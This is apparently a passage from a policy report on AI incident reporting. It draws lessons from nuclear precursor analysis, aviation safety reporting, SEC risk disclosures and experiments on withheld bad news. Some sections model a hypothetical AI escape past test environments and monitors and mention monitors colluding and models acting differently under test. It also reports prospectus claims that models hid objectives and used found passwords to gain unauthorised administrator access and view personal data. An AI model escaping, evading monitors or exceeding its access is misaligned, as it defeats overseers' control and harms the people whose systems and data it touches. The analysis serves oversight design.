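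One way to check the method is to apply it to the years before the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island. The NRC's analysts put the chance of core damage at 40% for a fire at Browns Ferry in 1975 and 30% for an instrument failure at Rancho Seco in 1978. If those figures are right, there was a 58% chance that at least one of the two events would end in core damage, so the 1979 accident should not have come as a great surprise. But the analysts made these estimates after the accident had shown that a meltdown was possible.

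### Davis-Besse, before and after Three Mile Island

In 2002 workers at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio found that leaking coolant had corroded the steel lid of the reactor vessel. Debris could also have clogged the drain used to recirculate emergency cooling water, and some emergency pumps might not have worked properly. The NRC estimated that together these faults had added 6 in 1,000 to the chance of core damage. As of July 2024, this was still the most recent event on the list of significant precursors. That record is well within the goal of no more than one a year that the NRC (1999) had set.

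Analysing the faults together was important because the NRC's inspection process usually rates each of an operator's failings separately, and a clogged drain is much more dangerous in a plant whose reactor vessel may burst. Similarly, a weak test environment at an AI developer is much more dangerous if a monitor is also broken, and the developer's reports may understate that danger if two teams each describe their own problem as minor.

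Davis-Besse is on the list seven times, and its first entry is the best argument for sharing reports. In September 1977, a false signal reduced the flow of water to one of the plant's steam generators. A relief valve opened and closed repeatedly, then stuck open and let coolant escape. The operators misread how much water was in the reactor and turned off the emergency pumps, but recovered in time.

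Devanney's *A Little Background* describes what happened next at Babcock & Wilcox, which had designed the reactor. On 1 November an engineer, Joe Kelly, wrote a polite memo suggesting that the company warn its other customers. A colleague in the department that trained operators replied sarcastically that the operators had done the right thing, since everything had turned out well. In February 1978 Bert Dunn, who was in charge of emergency cooling, sent a much stronger memo.

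The warning still didn't reach the other plants. Thirteen months later, a relief valve stuck open at Three Mile Island, another Babcock & Wilcox plant. The operators again cut back the emergency cooling, and this time part of the core melted. Such valves had already stuck open nine times at Babcock & Wilcox plants, and the company had not told its customers.

The regulator had an event report on the 1977 incident, so better reporting to the government would not have been enough. Operators at other plants needed the information, and an estimate of the probability of core damage might not have prompted anyone to give it to them. The NRC later put that probability at 1 in 1,000 for the incident, the lowest figure that counts as significant. Its calculation covered one event at one plant, but the same misunderstanding could have occurred in every control room with similar instructions.

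### What the NRC publishes and what it holds back

NRC's *Accident Sequence Precursor (ASP) Program* describes an online database where anyone can search the precursors by plant, year, cause and probability, and read the final analyses. The public can see, for example, that a named plant had a broken generator for 96 days and how much danger that added.

The NRC treats security information differently. After the attacks of September 2001, it took its website offline and restored it without material that it thought could help terrorists. Its precursor programme still excludes security-related event reports. The NRC publishes its 2025 security inspection results in combined form, and its 2024 precursor report mentions a security finding at the Millstone plant in Connecticut only to explain why the programme didn't analyse it.

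This division works because an attacker can do little with news that a generator failed last spring. The operator has usually fixed the generator by the time the report is out, and the attacker would still have to get past armed guards. The line is harder to draw for AI. A report that a model escaped from its test environment is about safety, but a description of the flaw it used is also useful to an attacker, who may be able to exploit it from another country.

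### Why pilots report their own mistakes to NASA

A pilot who descends to the wrong altitude may be the only person who knows why. She could lose her licence for telling the regulator, so she has a good reason to keep quiet. The Aviation Safety Reporting System addresses this by having people in aviation send their reports to NASA, which doesn't regulate airlines and removes the names. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) can't use a report to punish anyone unless it concerns a crime or an accident.

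People had sent more than two million reports to the US Aviation Safety Reporting System by 2023, an average of over 40,000 a year since it began in 1975, according to *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI*. These reports have revealed hazards that no other source did. The paper attributes this success to legal protection for people who report, the use of NASA to run the system, and the FAA's decision to involve the industry early in the design.

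The number of reports can't show how often something happens, because people choose whether to report. Suppose pilots report 10% of 1,000 runway mix-ups one year and 25% of 800 the next. Mix-ups fall by a fifth, but reports double from 100 to 200. Rule-breaking is probably overrepresented in the reports, because pilots who think they have broken a rule have more to gain from the protection than those who only saw something worrying. The rule of three doesn't apply either, since events can happen in a month without reports.

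Voluntary reports are better for finding new dangers than for measuring whether safety is improving. One good report is enough to show that a hazard exists. If ten pilots describe the same confusing chart, somebody can redraw it without knowing how many others misread it.

Railways copied aviation's voluntary reporting system with much less success. NASA runs both systems, but only 23 of about 800 American railway companies joined, and some of those left because they thought the system was ineffective. Having a trusted outsider collect the reports is therefore not enough. AI developers may be as hard to persuade as the railways because they compete fiercely and have almost no trade unions. In aviation, unions help to run another of the FAA's voluntary schemes.

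### Seven choices in designing a reporting system

*Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI*, published by the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, reviews incident reporting in nine American sectors, including nuclear power and aviation. It describes reporting systems by seven design choices, and the nuclear and aviation systems differ on most of them.

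| Choice | Options | Nuclear event reports | Aviation Safety Reporting System |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goal | Learning or accountability | Both | Learning |
| Who reports to whom | Companies, staff, users, victims, outsiders or governments | Plant operators to the regulator | Mainly individuals to NASA |
| Type of incident | Safety, security or rights | Safety, with security handled separately | Safety |
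| How far the risk has developed | From a hazard to actual harm | All stages | Mostly hazards and near misses |
| Enforcement | Voluntary or mandatory | Mandatory | Voluntary |
| Identity of the reporter | Open, confidential or anonymous | Open | Confidential, with names removed |
| What happens afterwards | Sharing, publication, audit or regulatory action | Publication, risk analysis, inspection and possible penalties | Analysis and safety warnings |

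Systems that pursue both learning and accountability are rare, according to the review, because the two goals call for opposite designs. People disclose more in confidence than they do to someone who can punish them. The nuclear system combines the two goals partly because an inspector at the plant can see the effects of events that operators leave out of their reports, while a pilot's momentary confusion leaves nothing to inspect. An AI developer keeps logs of what its models do, so in this respect it is more like a nuclear plant, provided that inspectors can read the logs.

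Near misses are valuable for learning because they are so common. In one hospital study, 82% of reported safety incidents caused no harm and fewer than 1% caused major harm. Another estimate is that near misses are up to 300 times as common as harmful events. But they should not all be treated alike, because in the NRC's figures two precursors carried more risk than the other 72 combined.

Mandatory reporting usually applies to severe harm, and its success depends on how the rule is worded. The review cites work by Kesari, which found that complaints about identity theft fell by about 10% on average in American states that require companies to report data breaches to the state attorney general. Some states exempted encrypted data, so companies didn't report breaches even when the thief had also taken the encryption key. Where states closed that loophole, consumer complaints about data breaches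 fell by about 13%. California's SB 53 and the EU's AI Act, which set deadlines for reporting AI incidents, could have similar gaps.

Too many reporting rules can be as bad as loopholes. In cybersecurity, 22 federal agencies run at least 45 reporting requirements, some of which overlap, so the data are hard to combine. Gailmard, Spence and colleagues argue in *Known Unknowns and Unknown Unknowns* that broad or vague rules for AI would either discourage companies from reporting or flood the regulator with poor reports. They propose that reporting be mandatory at first only for a narrow set of severe events, and voluntary for everything else. This would work for harm that has already happened, but a precursor to a catastrophe may cause no harm, and a developer could choose not to report it. Precursors to the worst outcomes therefore seem to belong on the mandatory list.

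The review selected sectors that already had well-established reporting, and it doesn't compare the costs of reporting with the benefits. It is better evidence about how to design a reporting system than about how much one would improve safety.

### What an AI precursor would be

A precursor is an event in which at least one safeguard fails. Astra's skill at hacking is a risk factor but not a precursor, because no safeguard has failed. Suppose a model tries to copy itself out of its developer's network. It has to break out of its test environment, which fails to contain it 2% of the time, get past an automatic monitor, which misses 10% of attempts, and finish before the staff react, which it does 20% of the time. An attempt therefore has a 0.02 × 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.0004 chance of success, or 1 in 2,500.

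Suppose a model breaks out of its test environment and the monitor stops it. The NRC's method would treat the test environment as failed, but would not lower the monitor's estimated chance of failing just because it worked this time. The chance that such an event would end in a successful escape is 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.02, or 1 in 50. A press release might describe the same event as proof that the safeguards worked.

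The arithmetic in the example is easy, but its numbers are invented, and nobody yet has good ones to replace them. The nuclear industry also had something simpler to model. Every sequence its analysts study ends in core damage, and they know from physics that fuel overheats without cooling. AI could cause many kinds of disaster, and experts disagree about how most of them would unfold. Delaney and Maheshwari suggest means, motive and opportunity as headings for risk reports. These would be a sensible start for models in internal use, but they aren't an agreed list of sequences.

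Even nuclear risk models omit some hazards. The NRC's plant models did not all include earthquakes until 2017, and in 2024 most still didn't cover fires or floods that start inside the plant. Analysts have to judge those risks by other means, even though the Browns Ferry fire was one of the worst precursors on record. A similar risk model for AI would probably have larger gaps, and an event outside the known accident sequences would look harmless.

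Safeguards for AI may also fail together. If the monitor is a copy of the model it watches, it may miss exactly the tricks that the model would try. Raising its chance of missing an attempt from 10% to 80% increases the risk after a break-out from 1 in 50 to about 1 in 6. The NRC's models include such shared weaknesses in reactors. Unlike a diesel generator, though, an AI model may behave differently when it recognises that it is being tested.

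Regulators also lack exposure data for AI, meaning a count of the occasions when something could have gone wrong. Three break-outs in 1,000 runs would be much more alarming than three in ten million. For reactors, the count is years of operation. Gailmard and colleagues point out that there is no standard way to track how people use AI and what happens as a result. A developer can count the runs on its own servers and could include the number in each report, but nobody can count the runs of a model that people have downloaded.

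Reactors also change slowly, so a failure rate from ten years ago is still useful. A frontier model may be obsolete in months. The test environments, monitors and alarm procedures around it probably last longer, so it makes sense to collect failure rates for those and to estimate separately how often each new model behaves in ways they have to catch or contain.

According to the National Academy of Engineering, the nuclear programme mainly aimed to measure the combined risk from all plants rather than the risk from each one. Frontier developers could pool their data in the same way. Each developer has too few events to learn much about its own safeguards, and a combined figure would reveal less about any one company. The analysts would need to be independent of the companies and of the officials who approve models, as the NRC's commissioners insisted for their own programme in 1998. Reading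 the reports need not take many people, since the NRC's programme handles only 100 to 200 reports a year. Building and maintaining a model of every plant is harder, and the US AI Safety Institute had a budget of just $10 million in 2024.

Developers could start reporting events before anyone has reliable probabilities. A report could list, in order, the safeguards that failed, those that held and those that had not yet been tested, along with the number of similar runs. An engineer at another company should be able to understand it, just as an engineer at another plant can understand a nuclear event report. The regulator could then ask every developer with a similar safeguard to say by a fixed date whether it had found the same weakness. If the nuclear regulator had made a request like that in 1978, the operators at Three Mile Island would have received Kelly's question.

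## What company filings tell investors about risk

Companies on the American stock market, unlike nuclear operators, write their reports mainly for investors rather than for a regulator that can shut them down. Since December 2005, most of them have had to describe their main risks every year. Thousands do so, which makes their filings the largest body of risk disclosure. Anthropic and SpaceX, which owns the AI developer xAI, joined these companies in 2026.

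### What companies must disclose

Item 105 of Regulation S-K, a rule of the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), requires a company to discuss the material factors that make an investment in it speculative or risky. The discussion appears in the prospectus a company publishes before it first sells shares to the public and in its annual report, Form 10-K. Small companies can leave it out of the annual report. The SEC discourages warnings that would fit any company, such as the danger of a recession. Since 2020, it has required companies to put these warnings at the end under a separate heading, and to add a two-page summary if the discussion exceeds 15 pages.

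A fact is material if there is a substantial likelihood that a reasonable investor would consider it important. Strauss, O'Reilly and colleagues (2025) point out in *Governing AI Through SEC Disclosure* that when an event may never happen, American courts weigh its probability against its magnitude. Campos and colleagues also multiply probability by severity in their framework for AI developers, but they count harm to society, whereas securities law is concerned with harm to the investment.

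Suppose an AI developer is worth $1 trillion and has a 1 in 1,000 chance each year of causing a disaster that would bankrupt it and do $20 trillion of damage to other people. The expected loss is $1 billion a year for shareholders, or 0.1% of the company's value, and $20 billion a year for everyone else. An investor might reasonably worry more about a rival cutting its prices. Some harms cost the company nothing. If a hiring model rejects the same group of people at thousands of employers and nobody sues, its developer may have nothing to report.

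Human extinction would kill the owners of every asset, so knowing its probability doesn't help anyone choose between AI shares and government bonds. Smaller catastrophes matter more to a pension fund that owns shares across the whole market, because it would lose money on its other holdings too. But Item 105 covers the risk of investing in the company that files the report, not the risk that this company poses to the rest of the fund's portfolio.

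### Whether investors learn anything from risk factors

*The Information Content of Mandatory Risk Factor Disclosures in Corporate Filings* (Campbell, Chen and colleagues, 2014) compared what companies wrote in these sections during the rule's first few years with the risks they already faced. Riskier companies wrote more, and they wrote most about the kinds of risk they faced. Investors then treated companies that disclosed more as riskier. So the sections contained some information, at least at first.

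Specific warnings seem more useful than general ones. In *The Benefits of Specific Risk-Factor Disclosures* (2016), Hope, Hu and Lu used software to measure how much of each risk-factor section consisted of details such as names, places, dates and sums of money. Share prices reacted more strongly to the more specific sections, and analysts were better able to judge those companies' risks.

*Lazy Prices* (Cohen, Malloy and Nguyen, 2020) compared each company's reports from 1995 to 2014 with its own earlier ones. Most companies copy most of their text from the previous report. An investor who bet against the companies that changed their wording, and bought those that didn't, would have earned up to 1.88% a month more than the usual measures of risk could explain. Changes to the risk-factor section were especially informative. Share prices barely moved when the reports came out, which suggests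 that few investors noticed the information they contained.

*The Evolution of 10-K Textual Disclosure* (Dyer, Lang and Stice-Lawrence, 2017) found that annual reports became longer, more repetitive and less specific between 1996 and 2013. Risk factors were one of three topics that accounted for nearly all of the extra length. *Are Risk Factor Disclosures Still Relevant?* (Beatty, Cheng and Zhang, 2019) found that before the 2008 financial crisis, investors reacted to unexpected warnings that a company might struggle to raise money, but that the reaction weakened afterwards.

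One likely reason is that a company that leaves out a risk may have to defend the omission in court, while one that lists a hundred remote risks loses little. The studies also measure only whether disclosure helped investors. A risk section could predict share prices well without giving a hospital any information about the model it depends on.

### AI in annual reports

Uberti-Bona Marin, Rijsbosch and colleagues (2025) conducted the largest study of AI risk in annual reports, *Are Companies Taking AI Risks Seriously?* They searched more than 30,000 filings from over 7,000 companies, covering 2020 to 2024, for terms such as "machine learning" and "chatbot". To check the search, they read 385 of the matches and found only two that weren't about AI.

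The share of companies that mentioned AI among their risks rose from 4% for 2020 to 43% for 2024, with most of the increase after 2022. About 26% of companies in 2024 mentioned AI as a risk but not in the description of their business, while only 7% did the reverse. Some of the 26% may have had real worries about other people's use of AI, such as to write better phishing emails. Others may have copied a paragraph that their lawyers recommended. The average company had 2.7 sentences on AI risk, too few to explain much.

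Larger companies are more likely to mention AI. The Conference Board, a business research group, found that more than 70% of S&P 500 companies disclosed AI as a risk in 2025, up from 12% in 2023 (Jenkins, 2025, *Risk Factors*). The most common concern, named by 38% of the companies, was damage to their reputation, for example if a tool for customers might fail or mishandle private data. Another 20% named cybersecurity, and many named legal and regulatory risk.

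Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues read the sentences about AI in 50 company filings for 2024. The filings came from the ten largest American technology companies, 20 companies chosen at random, and 20 that had mentioned AI as a risk for the first time without describing it as part of their business. Two researchers sorted 444 sentences by type of risk and agreed on at least 82% of them for every type. The most common were legal and competitive risks, such as the cost of complying with the EU's AI Act or the danger of falling behind competitors. Many companies also mentioned harms that matter to society, mostly cyberattacks, fraud and breaches of privacy.

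None of the 50 companies in the sample, which included Alphabet, Meta and Microsoft, mentioned dangerous capabilities, job losses caused by AI or AI's effect on the environment. Yet Alphabet's Google DeepMind had published a safety framework in May 2024 that covered models capable of helping with biological attacks and hacking. Alphabet had therefore already told the public about a catastrophic risk that the researchers didn't find in its filings. It didn't necessarily break the rule, because its lawyers could have decided that the danger wasn't material to a company of its size.

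The large technology companies also tended to blame others for the harms they did mention. Meta, for example, warned that it might not have "insight into, or control over" how third parties use AI. Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues found vague language in all three groups, but they didn't measure it systematically, and their sample of 50 companies was small. Their search could also have missed risks that companies described without using the chosen terms.

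### News between annual reports

When an event is too important to leave until the next annual report, a company announces it in a current report, Form 8-K, usually within four business days. The form has a numbered item for each kind of event, such as a bankruptcy or a major contract.

Strauss and colleagues collected 7,856 current reports about AI that 1,741 companies filed between November 2022 and September 2025. Almost all concerned commercial matters such as partnerships, licences and financial results, and few dealt with safety. The researchers used a small language model, GPT-5 nano, to classify the tone of the reports that had enough text. It rated about two-thirds of them (4,952) as positive, 1,367 as negative and 1,121 as neutral.

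That figure needs a comparison, because companies may be just as positive about everything else they announce. A negative tone also isn't the same as useful information about risk. Where companies put their AI news is a better sign of a gap. They most often used Item 8.01, a voluntary category for anything that doesn't fit elsewhere, which suggests that they weren't sure what the rules required. The largest technology companies rarely used current reports for AI. Amazon, Meta, Nvidia, Microsoft and Alphabet filed 56 between them in nearly three years.

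### The rule for cyber incidents

In 2023 the SEC added Item 1.05 to Form 8-K, for cybersecurity incidents. A company must describe the nature, scope and timing of a material incident and its likely effect on the business. The four-business-day deadline starts when the company decides that the incident is material, not when it discovers the incident, but it must decide without unreasonable delay. A second rule requires companies to explain each year how they manage cyber risk and who on the board oversees it.

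For security reasons, the SEC lets companies leave out technical details that would get in the way of their response, and it lets the Attorney General delay a report that would seriously endanger national security or public safety. This is a form of tiered disclosure. Criminals can still exploit the duty to report. In November 2023, shortly before companies had to comply, a ransomware gang complained to the SEC that one of its victims, the software company MeridianLink, had not reported the attack.

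Strauss and colleagues think the rule has worked because companies now disclose incidents faster and more comparably, and seem to spend more on cybersecurity. They offer little measurement to support this. Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues note that researchers still disagree about whether earlier SEC guidance on cyber risk made disclosures better or only longer. Companies also used the new item to report incidents that weren't material, perhaps to be safe. In May 2024 an SEC official asked them to report those under Item 8.01 instead, so that investors could tell which incidents were material.

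### Copying the cyber rule for AI

Strauss and colleagues propose a similar item for AI incidents. A company would have to report when its use of AI had a meaningful effect on its operations, customers, compliance or finances. Their examples include a model that sets the wrong price for loans, an outage that interrupts a service, and the sudden loss of another company's model that a product depends on. Companies would also add a section to their annual reports describing how they use AI, who oversees it, how they test it and which suppliers they rely on. Standard electronic labels would let analysts compare the disclosures.

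The section on suppliers could be the most useful part for catastrophic risk. If every listed hospital chain and electricity company named the AI model it depended on, a regulator could see how many would fail together. But attackers could use the names as a list of targets, as they could with the chemical plants' worst-case scenarios. A company could instead publish how heavily it relies on one supplier and give the supplier's name only to its regulator.

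The incident item would be much less useful for catastrophic risk, because a near miss, such as a break-out that a monitor stops, often costs the company nothing. Strauss and colleagues partly address this by suggesting that the SEC's guidance also treat significant changes to a model's safeguards as material. They still prefer to judge AI by its effects on business rather than by what they call "abstract" capabilities. On that basis, OpenAI would have to report Astra's hacking ability only once it affected the company's business.

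Harm from AI may also be too small, relative to a company's revenue, to count as material. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026), a close reading of the company's prospectus, reports revenue of $16.8 billion in the third quarter of 2026. Damage of $1 billion, enough to count as a catastrophe in California, would be about 6% of that, and Anthropic might have to pay only a fraction of the damage. Such an event would surely be material anyway, because customers would leave and governments would react. An event with the same cause but a tenth of the damage might not be.

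A company could also object that it must already disclose material events whatever their cause, and that it is often hard to say whether AI was the cause. A bank that misprices its loans may not know for months whether to blame the model, the data or the person who approved them. Supporters of a dedicated item can reply that it gives companies a clear place to report and makes the reports easier for outsiders to find. That would help researchers, but it wouldn't reveal events that the company judges immaterial.

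The SEC's rules on regular reporting mostly apply to companies with publicly traded shares. Since 2012, a company can have up to 2,000 shareholders before it must register, up from 500, and employees who received shares as pay don't count. Strauss and colleagues want to tighten these limits because the current ones left OpenAI and Anthropic outside the reporting system in 2025. Anthropic has since joined by choice. OpenAI submitted a draft prospectus in June 2026, according to CBS News' *OpenAI says it filed confidential IPO*, but the draft is confidential. In September the company ruled out a listing that year, according to The National's *OpenAI rules out 2026 IPO as Sam Altman flags AI safety risks* (2026).

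### What Anthropic and SpaceX told investors

Anthropic published its prospectus on 26 October 2026 and raised a record $81.3 billion when it listed its shares in November, according to CBS News in *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO*. Ortutay (2026) reported in *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include possible harms from runaway AI* that risk factors fill 93 of the prospectus's 335 pages, compared with 38 pages in SpaceX's. They total 69,800 words, more than four times as many as Meta used when it went public, according to Mills (2026) in *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks*.

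Anthropic warns that advanced AI could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity", especially if people misuse it or let it act with a high degree of autonomy. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction, the Pentagon*, quotes several more specific warnings:

- Anthropic's models write a large and growing share of its code and do more and more of its research, including research on safety. A misaligned model, meaning one that pursues aims its developer didn't intend, could undermine that work or plant weaknesses in future models.
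- The models have become better at getting around some safety techniques, including by hiding their objectives, so Anthropic may become less able to measure how well aligned they are.
- A catastrophe could be too expensive for any single insurer to cover, and perhaps for the whole insurance industry.

These are much more informative than the sentences that Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues found in 2024. The first describes how harm could happen, and in the second the company admits that one of its own measurements may be getting worse. Anthropic also warns that its models' capabilities may advance faster than it can develop and test safeguards for them.

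The prospectus also describes past incidents. Mills reports that four Anthropic models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems during cybersecurity tests. In one case, a model used a password it had found to gain administrator privileges, collected more passwords, changed settings and looked at someone's personal information. Anthropic wrote that it had found no evidence that the models pursued goals beyond their tasks or tried to evade oversight.

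Securities law gives companies a strong reason to include such events. People who buy shares in an offering can sue if the prospectus omits a material fact, and they don't have to prove that the company meant to mislead them. Companies can also be sued for calling a danger hypothetical after it has happened. In 2023 a federal appeals court let investors sue Facebook for presenting the misuse of its users' data as a possibility when it had already happened.

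Mowshowitz argues that Anthropic's prospectus mentions existential risk only briefly, treats alignment mostly as an ordinary engineering problem and plays down the danger "quite a lot" to sound like a normal company. Nolan reports that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has publicly put the chance that AI destroys humanity at between 10% and 25%. An investor who read only that AI "could" pose an existential risk would probably guess a much lower figure.

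SpaceX's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) came out five months earlier, in May. According to MLex's *SpaceX unit xAI faces intense regulatory scrutiny, says initial US S-1 filing* (2026), SpaceX's discussion of xAI warned about the cost of complying with AI laws in the EU, California and New York, and about the "Spicy Mode" of xAI's chatbot, Grok, which could produce explicit images of people without their consent. SpaceX also warned that it could lose access to some markets because of investigations into sexualised images, as Satter, Wang and Dastin reported for Reuters. These warnings are specific, but they start from what a regulator might do to SpaceX. After the listing, a shareholder group complained to the SEC that the company hadn't mentioned the departure of xAI's co-founders, according to Bloomberg Government's *SpaceX IPO Filing Draws Investor Scrutiny Over xAI Omissions*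 (2026).

### The prospectus and the risk report

Anthropic also publishes risk reports. In its August 2026 report, it raised its assessment of the risk that misaligned models pose in high-stakes settings from "very low" to "low", according to a news item on the trading platform Webull. Anthropic thought its existing arguments would probably still support "very low", but recent disclosures about how models behaved in cybersecurity tests had made it less certain.

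| | Prospectus, October 2026 | Risk report, August 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Main question | What could reduce the value of the shares? | How likely are the models to contribute to a catastrophe? |
| Misaligned models | Could do harm at scale, and are becoming harder to measure | Risk is "low", up from "very low" |
| Misuse for hacking | Included | Not one of the main threats |
| Biological weapons | Misuse in biology could do even greater harm than hacking | One of the main threats |

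The "existential risks to humanity" in Anthropic's prospectus don't necessarily contradict the "low" risk in its risk report. The prospectus mostly describes how bad things could get as AI advances, while the risk report estimates how dangerous the current models are. A warning about severity is hard to act on without a probability, and so is "low" without a number. Some readers would be relieved to learn that "low" meant 1 in 1,000 a year, while others would want the models switched off.

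The February 2026 edition of Anthropic's *Risk Report* shows more of its reasoning than the prospectus does. Its case on sabotage rests on separate claims, including what earlier models did, what behavior training rewards and what tests found before release. An expert can dispute any of these claims. An investor who disagrees with a risk factor in the prospectus has much less to dispute, because the warning includes no argument about how likely the harm is.

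But the prospectus covers topics that the risk report leaves out. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, Mowshowitz finds it odd that Anthropic excluded hacking from the report's main threats, which were misalignment, automated AI research, and chemical and biological weapons. The report also covered events only up to 15 July, and the trust that helps govern Anthropic had not used its power to ask for an outside review. The two documents would be more useful if each risk factor in the prospectus cited the evidence in the risk report. Anthropic may be reluctant to do this because, as it warns investors, people may use its public statements about AI risk against it in court.

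In *Anthropic’s IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI’s risks to investors*, Chakravorti (2026) points out that harms to other people appear in the prospectus only as possible costs to Anthropic. With Oxfam, he has compiled a register of 103 AI risks that records who was harmed by each one, such as a doctor whose skills declined from relying too much on an algorithm. The prospectus mentions overreliance on AI once and never mentions the loss of skills. Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, a type of company that must balance profit against the interests of the people it affects, and Delaware law already requires it to report periodically on how it has served them. Chakravorti proposes that it also publish a separate "Public Risk Statement" covering, for example, who checks the AI's work and whether those people have the time, records and authority to overrule it.

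The hospitals and banks that use Anthropic's models know the answers to those questions better than the company does, so it would have to collect the answers from them. Enforcement would also be weak. Under Delaware law, only shareholders can sue a public benefit corporation for neglecting the public, and in a listed company they need to own at least 2% of the shares or $2 million worth, whichever is less. A patient harmed because an overworked doctor trusted a model could not bring such a suit unless she was also a large shareholder.

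## Experiments on when firms and auditors report bad news

Anthropic's prospectus contained a lot of bad news about the company, partly because investors can sue over omissions. But a prospectus doesn't have to include most of what a developer knows about its models, so the developer often decides for itself whether to report it. According to one economic theory, companies should choose to report nearly everything, because readers will assume the worst about any company that stays silent. In a laboratory experiment, people often kept quiet anyway, and in a field experiment in India, auditors also hid bad news when the companies they audited paid them.

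### Why silence should give a company away

Suppose five developers run the same safety test and get scores of 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5, where 5 is the safest. Customers can't see the scores, but they know that every developer has one, and they pay more for a model they think is safer. If nobody publishes, customers expect the average, which is 3, so the developers with a 5 and a 4 can gain by publishing. Once they have, the average among the silent developers is 2, so the developer with a 3 publishes. That lowers the average to 1.5, and the developer with a 2 publishes. Only the developer with a 1 stays silent, and customers can infer its score from its silence.

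Economists call this process unravelling. If it always worked, nobody would need a law on disclosure. But it depends on several conditions:

- **Publishing is free.** If publishing costs the equivalent of 0.6 points, in staff time or in help to competitors, the developer with a 2 stays silent, because it would gain only 0.5.
- **Readers can check what a developer publishes.** Otherwise the developer with a 1 can claim a 5, and customers have no reason to believe anyone.
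- **Readers know that the developer has a result.** Suppose five more developers, equally safe on average, never ran the test. If the developers with a 1 and a 2 join them in saying nothing, the silent group averages about 2.6, so neither has a reason to publish.
- **Readers are sceptical.** If customers assume that any silent developer would score 2.5, the developers with a 1 and a 2 stay silent, and customers overrate them by a point on average.

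AI reporting often fails to meet these conditions. Outsiders can rarely check an internal test and may not know that it took place. Security is also an accepted reason for developers to say nothing, so a developer can cite it to withhold an embarrassing result.

The third condition looks the easiest to fix. A rule could require developers to list every test they ran, even when they withhold the result, and attackers would learn very little from the list. Readers could then distinguish a developer that withheld a result from one that never ran the test. Developers might respond by skipping tests that could go badly, so the rule would work better if a regulator also required every developer to run certain tests.

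### Silence in the laboratory

Jin, Luca and Martin (2021) tested the theory in *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?* with a simple two-player game. The sender had private information and could disclose or withhold it. The receiver then had to act on the sender's disclosure or silence. The researchers also asked the players about their beliefs, including what senders expected receivers to do.

Senders disclosed good news and withheld bad news, so the unravelling stopped early. How much they withheld depended strongly on how they expected receivers to respond, and on average their expectations were right. Many receivers weren't sceptical enough about silence, so it made sense for senders to hide bad news.

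The receivers made this mistake when they didn't get repeated feedback. People who use a chatbot every day often see its ordinary errors, and may learn to distrust a company that doesn't mention them. Nobody gets repeated feedback about what it means when a developer doesn't mention biological weapons, because the public might never find out what the company knew, or might find out only after a disaster. Somebody else, such as a regulator or a journalist, would have to make a habit of asking why a result is missing.

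A laboratory game leaves out lawsuits, reputations and employees who leak information, which should all make a real company more forthcoming. A regulator who reads system cards for a living is probably also harder to fool than a player in an experiment. But professionals miss things too. Share prices barely moved when companies changed the wording of their risk factors, even though the changes contained useful information. The experiment shows that hiding bad news can benefit whoever hides it, even in a setting much simpler than the AI industry, but it doesn't measure how much any AI company hides.

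Bad news is also harder to define in AI. When OpenAI announced that Astra had reached its Critical level, it was reporting a danger but also telling customers that the model was extremely capable. News of a weak safeguard or a skipped test has no such appeal to customers. If developers behave like the senders in the game, they will be more willing to disclose dangerous capabilities than failures of their own precautions.

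### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

Auditors can check self-serving reports, but companies usually choose and pay their own auditors, who then have a reason to please them. *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) studied this problem in Gujarat, India.

Since 1996, a court-ordered scheme had required Gujarat's most polluting factories to hire an auditor, who visited three times a year, measured pollution and reported to the state regulator. Auditors had to renew their certificates every two years, could audit the same plant for no more than three years in a row, and could lose their certificates for filing false reports. But plants could still shop around for a lenient auditor. Plants paid about 24,000 rupees for an audit. Most were textile plants, where a proper audit cost roughly 40,000. Some auditors probably took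 no measurements at all.

The researchers and the regulator ran a two-year experiment with 473 plants, starting in 2009. They left about half under the old system and made four changes for the rest:

- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random.
- A central fund paid the auditors a flat fee of 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the work and leave a small profit.
- Engineering colleges made unannounced visits to repeat 20% of the auditors' readings.
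- In the second year, pay depended on how closely an auditor's readings matched the colleges' readings. The more accurate half of the auditors earned 52,500 rupees per audit and the least accurate quarter earned 35,000.

Toward the end of the second year, the colleges also took readings at a sample of plants under the old system, where the auditors weren't expecting them. These are the results for particles in boiler smoke:

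| Readings under the old system | Auditors | Colleges |
|---|---|---|
| Above the legal limit | 7% | 59% |
| Just below it (75% to 100% of the limit) | 73% | 19% |

The auditors seem to have made up readings that were low enough to pass but not so low that they attracted attention. Across all pollutants, they falsely reported 29% of readings as within the limit. The new system reduced these false reports by about 80%. Some audit firms worked under both systems at once and reported more pollution at the plants in the new one, so the improvement didn't come from attracting more honest people.

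Plants in the new system also polluted less than the others, by 0.21 standard deviations about six months after the last audits. The drop came mainly from water pollution and from the dirtiest plants, and the share of readings within the legal limit hardly changed. This is probably because the regulator treated large violations much more severely. It threatened closure or cut off a plant's utilities in more than 70% of cases where pollution was over ten times the limit, but in fewer than 10% where it was less than one and a half times the limit. The size of the average effect is uncertain, because a few extremely dirty plants under the old system account for part of it. Capping the top 1% of readings reduced the effect to 0.11 standard deviations.

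The researchers introduced the changes together, so they can't say how much each one contributed. Reported pollution jumped when auditors began to be paid for accuracy, which suggests that this pay helped. The changes also probably depend on one another. An auditor with a higher fee but no checks could take the extra money and still give the plant favorable reports. Duflo and colleagues tentatively estimate benefits of $7,300 and costs of $1,300 per plant, but they warn that the results might fade if auditors and checkers learned to collude.

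The new system didn't make more plants file reports. In the first year, about 30% of plants in the new system filed none, compared with 26% under the old one. Some had closed or disputed that the rule applied to them, but Duflo and colleagues suspect that especially dirty plants were less likely to file. Better auditors have little effect on a company that never submits an audit, unless the regulator treats a missing report as a bad one.

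### What tobacco and oil companies knew

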